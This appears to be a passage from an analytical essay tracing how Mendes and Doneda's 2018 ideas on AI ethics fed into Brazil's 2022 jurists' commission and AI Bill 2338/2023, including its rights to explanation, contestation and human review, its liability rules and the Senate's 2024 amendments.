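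Its main weakness is enforcement. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major sets of guidelines and concluded that they usually have no effect on decisions in AI development. A company that breaks its own code may face only weak penalties, such as some damage to its reputation or the loss of a professional membership. Hagendorff also thought such codes discourage binding law by giving legislators the impression that the industry can govern itself. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), on AI ethics in financial technology, uses the term "ethics lobbying" for the use of codes to delay legislation or weaken its enforcement.

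*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) makes the related criticism that ethics work inside a company depends on managers' approval and funding, and so mainly serves the company. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The 2018 article is open to this criticism because it recommends ethics partly for reputation and brand.

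Hagendorff's case was largely theoretical, but some evidence now exists on whether companies keep voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average was 53 per cent, and the best company, OpenAI, scored 83.3 per cent. On protecting model weights, the numerical values that a trained model runs on, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero does not prove that a company had no protection, though a promise that outsiders cannot check is a weak safeguard.

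Pinheiro (2024), in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal*, concluded that self-imposed ethics was not enough for Brazil and that the country needed a legal framework. He used liability as an example. A court cannot determine from a general commitment to responsibility whether the maker of a self-driving car must pay without being at fault, or who must prove what caused the crash.

These objections count against relying on ethics until legislation is passed, though they don't refute the more modest claim that ethics can complement law. Doneda and colleagues proposed no sanctions or outside checks for that period, so a company could use its ethics code as a reason to postpone regulation. Mendes and Doneda later helped draft binding rules as members of the commission of jurists on AI in 2022.

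### What is out of date

The 2018 article mostly describes AI as software that predicts something about a person or as a robot with a specific job. Mendes and Doneda cited the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that people use machines to replace humans only in particular functions, such as opening a door, driving a car or booking a haircut. They thought a robot able to do all of these was still very far off.

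That gap has narrowed. Developers now build robots on foundation models, large AI models adaptable to many purposes. *Robotics and embodied intelligence*, by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, reports that this is rapidly expanding the range of tasks robots can perform, although they still struggle with some. Using foundation models also complicates liability, since the company that trained the model may be neither the robot's manufacturer nor its user.

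Credit scoring still works much as the article describes, but general-purpose chatbots fit its account less well. A chatbot can give a false description of someone to anybody who asks, even if no bank or public body has made a decision about that person. The article's concern about false representations still applies, but a right to have automated decisions reviewed would not help where there is no decision to review.

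## The 2022 commission of jurists and the AI bill

By early 2022 the Brazilian Senate had three AI bills to consider, one of which the Chamber of Deputies had already passed. On 17 February Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a single text that could replace them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who had edited a book on the LGPD with Mendes and Doneda, chaired the commission, and Mendes was its rapporteur. The other members included Doneda, Bruno Bioni and Miriam Wimmer of the ANPD.

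The 2022 commission held twelve hearing panels over four days in April and May, collected 102 written submissions and organised an international seminar in June. Its final report ran to more than 900 pages, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the stenographic record of the commission's meetings. The draft law had just over 40 articles.

Some of the speakers had written with Mendes and Doneda. Cueva named them all in his closing speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The last panel, on ethics codes and other regulatory tools, included Carlos Affonso Souza and Norberto Andrade, who wrote the 2018 article with Mendes and Doneda, and Marcela Mattiuzzo, who had written with Mendes on algorithmic discrimination. Andrade represented Meta.

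### Doneda's part

Doneda set out his position at the first meeting, on 30 March 2022, which is transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He warned his colleagues against treating AI as simply the next step after the Marco Civil da Internet and the LGPD. Jurists had fairly settled concepts and tools when Congress passed those laws, but he thought they did not yet have them for AI. He therefore thought the members should look for the problems on which effective rules were urgent or at least feasible. He compared AI to the golem, a creature of Jewish legend that serves its maker but can grow out of control. He wanted the human element to be central, and he wanted rules that would encourage AI adoption while lowering its risks and providing legal certainty.

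This speech contains the clearest trace of the 2018 article in the 2022 commission's records. In it, Doneda listed five effects of handing decisions to machines: less human control, devalued human skills, eroded self-determination, easier misconduct and escalating bias. The article gives almost the same list, although most of it came from a paper on robotics research.

On 12 May he moderated the panel on bias and discrimination. In his opening remarks, which the Senado Federal transcribed, he described AI as part of the balance of power in society and said finding ways to correct its discriminatory effects was one of the main reasons the commission existed. The next day he opened the session on liability and oversight.

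After the hearings, the members split into five working groups. Doneda coordinated one, probably the group on concepts, foundations and principles. Cueva read out Doneda's name first among the five coordinators and concepts first among the five subjects, but he never said the two lists were in the same order. Filipe Medon, another member, recalled sharing the group's discussions with Doneda but did not name its subject. Mendes said the coordinators produced several chapters of the draft.

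Doneda was too ill to attend when the members approved the text on 1 December. According to Senado Federal, Mendes thanked him that day for teaching them to put the human being first. He died on 4 December, and the commission called his contributions indispensable in its notice of his death. On 6 December his colleagues delivered the draft to Pacheco. Mendes, speaking by video from Frankfurt, called the work a tribute to Doneda and said he had been essential to it. Bioni called him the intellectual mentor of a generation and read out his words of 30 March about the human element, which Bioni said came at the end of the draft's explanatory statement. The ANPD later named a prize after Doneda.

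Tributes from grieving friends are poor evidence of who drafted what. Mendes had also insisted on 1 December that the report was a collective work rather than hers, and that the members had agreed on it unanimously. The text of the bill is better evidence of which ideas survived, though it does not show who proposed them.

### From ethics codes to legal duties

Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023. In his justification, he named Doneda, in memoriam, among the commission's members but did not quote the speech (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*). He argued, much as Bioni had on 6 December, that the law should protect the weakest party and could do so without hindering innovation. Both men were probably drawing on the same explanatory statement.

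The bill is stricter than the 2018 article, which recommended that companies adopt ethical frameworks but proposed no penalty for ignoring them. Mendes had moved on from that position by 18 May 2022, when she summarised the hearings. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she said it was now possible to go a step beyond the previous decade's declarations of ethical principles. She reported that the speakers wanted concrete duties and procedures, because general principles may guide judges well without specifying what a developer should do.

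Under the bill, a company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction, and ordered to suspend its system. Article 30 also allows voluntary codes of practice. The regulator may treat a company's adoption of one as a sign of good faith, and must take it into account when setting a penalty. Ethics thus remains a complement to law, in line with the 2018 article.

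The bill's foundations include the centrality of the human person, the free development of personality and informational self-determination. If Doneda did lead the group on concepts and foundations, he may have helped choose them. But the last two were already in the LGPD, so any member could have copied them from there.

### Explanation and contestation

Article 7 of the bill entitles people to know, before they use an AI system or sign a contract involving one, that it is automated, what it is meant to decide, what part humans play and what categories of personal data it uses. Under Article 8, they can ask for an explanation of a particular result. The company must provide it free of charge, in language the person can understand, within fifteen days, a deadline it can extend once. The explanation must cover the main factors, the data and their source, and how much the system contributed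 to the decision.

These rights build on Article 20 of the LGPD, which also lets people ask about criteria and procedures, but only when a decision is fully automated. The bill also covers recommendations and predictions, so a bank could not avoid explaining a score just because an employee had signed the refusal. The 2018 article had criticized the secrecy that hides how such systems work. Article 8 does not give people the source code, which fits the doubts Mendes and Mattiuzzo had expressed about publishing it.

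Article 9, which sets out the right to contest a result, comes closest to the joint writings. A person may object to an inference that rests on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods, or that does not adequately consider the person's individuality. The last ground matches the 2018 article's objection to injustice by generalisation. The high earner in a low-income area described in the article could therefore challenge a bank's refusal even if the bank's figures were correct.

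Mendes and Doneda are one possible source for this clause. Another is Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two Oxford researchers who proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019 and also asked whether the methods were statistically reliable. The clause's emphasis on individuality is closer to the Brazilian article. The bill does not define how much individual attention is adequate, so the clause does not resolve the difficulty that Mendes and Mattiuzzo had left open.

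### Human review

Article 10 would restore the right to human review that the LGPD lost in 2018 and 2019. Anyone significantly affected by an AI decision could ask for human intervention or review. A company could refuse only if it proved that human review was impossible, and it would then have to re-examine the decision by another effective means. High cost would not be a sufficient reason to refuse, although cost was the main argument for the 2019 veto. If a decision could endanger someone's life or would be hard to reverse, Article 11 would require a human to make the final decision.

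These provisions go well beyond the 2018 article, which had said that no one yet knew exactly when humans should stay involved. They have several likelier sources. Doneda returned to the question with Wimmer in an article on AI failures, *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, where they investigated what might make human judgement necessary in automated decisions (Wimmer and Doneda, 2021). Wimmer also coordinated a working group, perhaps the one on rights. On 10 June 2022 she and Mendes moderated a seminar panel at which Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a data protection specialist, compared the LGPD with European law. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Zanfir-Fortuna pointed out that the European regulation guarantees both human intervention and a right to contest the decision, while the LGPD offers only a review.

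The bill also requires human supervisors of high-risk systems to be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and switch it off. These five points follow Article 14 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act almost one by one, so the wording very probably comes from there, though Mendes and Mattiuzzo had wanted reviewers to have similar knowledge and powers.

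### Discrimination and impact assessments

Article 12 prohibits AI systems that could cause direct or indirect discrimination, including through apparently neutral criteria. This covers the problem, raised in the 2018 article, that shopping habits or an address may stand in for race. Article 12 still allows a company to treat groups differently if it can show a reasonable and legitimate reason, which could permit practices such as the higher car insurance premiums that Mendes and Mattiuzzo discussed.

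The substance matches well, but Pacheco's justification attributes the legal definitions to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in 2022. Speakers at the hearings had also pressed the issue of discrimination. One of them, Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic racism, asked for more rigour and legal force, and Mendes repeated his call for explicit anti-racism in her May summary. Mendes and Mattiuzzo's work is closer to a duty in Article 20, which requires companies with high-risk systems to test them and to seek diversity in their design teams. Mendes and Mattiuzzo had recommended both measures in 2019.

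Companies would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system, documenting its risks and benefits. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and decisions on public benefits. The assessors would need functional independence. They would have to estimate how likely and serious the harms were, record how the company had reduced them, and keep the assessment up to date for as long as the system was in use. The company would send the assessment to the regulator and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets.

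The hearings are a more direct source for this than the 2018 article, which proposed nothing of the kind, or Mendes's 2019 essay, whose preventive duties came closer but concerned personal data. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of the research group Data Privacy Brasil, noted that none of the three earlier bills set out a procedure for assessing risk. Jamila Venturini, of the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales, asked for impact studies before public bodies use AI, with affected groups taking part and the results published. Zanfir-Fortuna described an American bill that would require large data holders to assess the impact of their algorithms.

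The risk categories show more European influence. Cueva had mentioned the EU drafts at the first meeting, giving subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups as examples of uses that might need tight control. Both are on the bill's short list of prohibited uses. A speaker at a later Senado Federal hearing said the European influence was quite explicit in the jurists' report.

### Who pays for the harm

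Article 27 of the bill would require the supplier or operator of an AI system to compensate the victim in full, however autonomous the system is. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be liable even without fault, in proportion to their part in the damage. For other systems, the law would presume fault unless the supplier or operator disproved it. The bill does not make AI systems legal persons, an option ranked below insurance in the 2018 article.

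This scheme probably comes from the European Parliament, which had recommended much the same division in 2020. Mendes said in her May summary that the speaker Dora Kaufman and a representative of the industry association P&D Brasil had both mentioned the European model. The Parliament also wanted operators of high-risk systems to carry liability insurance. The bill omits this requirement, the remedy that the 2018 article tended to favour.

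### What the Senate changed

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after receiving almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). By then Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, had rewritten much of it. His version keeps the rights but limits several of them to people affected by high-risk systems.

| Provision | Bill as introduced in 2023 | Text the Senate passed in 2024 |
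| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Any AI system | Kept |
| Explanation | Any AI system | High-risk systems only |
| Contestation | Any system with significant effects | High-risk systems only |
| Human review | Any system with significant effects | High-risk systems only |
| Non-discrimination | Any AI system | Kept |
| Impact assessment | High-risk systems | Kept |
| Civil liability | No fault needed for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others | Dropped in favour of existing consumer and civil law |

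Mendes had told her colleagues on 1 December 2022 that the rights would apply whatever a system's level of risk. Narrowing them therefore departs from the 2022 commission's design and makes the list of high-risk uses much more important. If legislators leave credit scoring off that list, an applicant refused by a bank's software would have to rely on Article 20 of the LGPD, which does not guarantee that a human will review her case. The change to liability matters less for consumers, because the Consumer Protection Code already protects them without proof of fault. Other victims may have a harder time, although the Senate's text lets judges shift the burden of proof when a system is too opaque for the victim to prove the case.

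*Rol de Direitos* (2025), a briefing for deputies by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, accepts that the rights should be graded but calls their inclusion in the bill non-negotiable. The Senate also kept the older data protection vocabulary. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, notes that privacy, data protection and informational self-determination are still among the bill's foundations and that the LGPD is a key part of its structure.

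Other cuts had little to do with Mendes and Doneda's ideas. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed some passages to get the bill through committee on 5 December, amid a dispute over whether AI systems should have to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil supported his late-November text as a balance between innovation and rights, but regretted that it weakened protections for workers.

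### The argument over innovation

Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta were among the bill's opponents before the Senate vote. Industry had made its main argument to the commission two and a half years earlier, on 29 April 2022, when Gustavo Camargo of P&D Brasil said that most industrial uses of AI carry little risk, and that too many duties could make them unviable and damage the economy. According to the Senate's transcript, he used another speaker's example to argue that the law should take into account what a system is for. He said a driverless vehicle sowing seeds on a farm is much less dangerous than a driverless car on a city street.

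The jurists took some of this advice. Their draft treats autonomous vehicles as high-risk only when they could physically harm people, allows companies to test products under supervision in a regulatory "sandbox", and lets the regulator set lighter conditions for small firms. But it requires a preliminary risk assessment of every AI system, including the one on the farm. The Senate made that assessment optional for most systems, which addresses much of Camargo's objection.

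When Mendes presented the draft on 1 December 2022, she replied that reducing the risks of AI also gives companies more legal certainty, and so benefits the market as well as the people affected. Defenders of the current text can point to more direct help, such as its incentives for public purchases of Brazilian AI systems and for test environments. CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, welcomed these incentives in a 2026 technical note.

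Both sides accept that rights and innovation are compatible, and Camargo said so at the end of his speech. They disagree about how many duties companies can bear. This is hard to settle because neither Camargo nor Mendes gave figures, whether for the cost of compliance or the value of legal certainty. The objection is strongest for small companies with low-risk products. It is weaker for banks and employers whose systems decide who gets a loan or a job, because mistakes there can do the most damage to a person's life.

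The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur in the Chamber. As of October 2026, the deputies had not voted on the bill and had postponed the vote until after that month's elections. If they amend the text, it will have to return to the Senate before it can become law.
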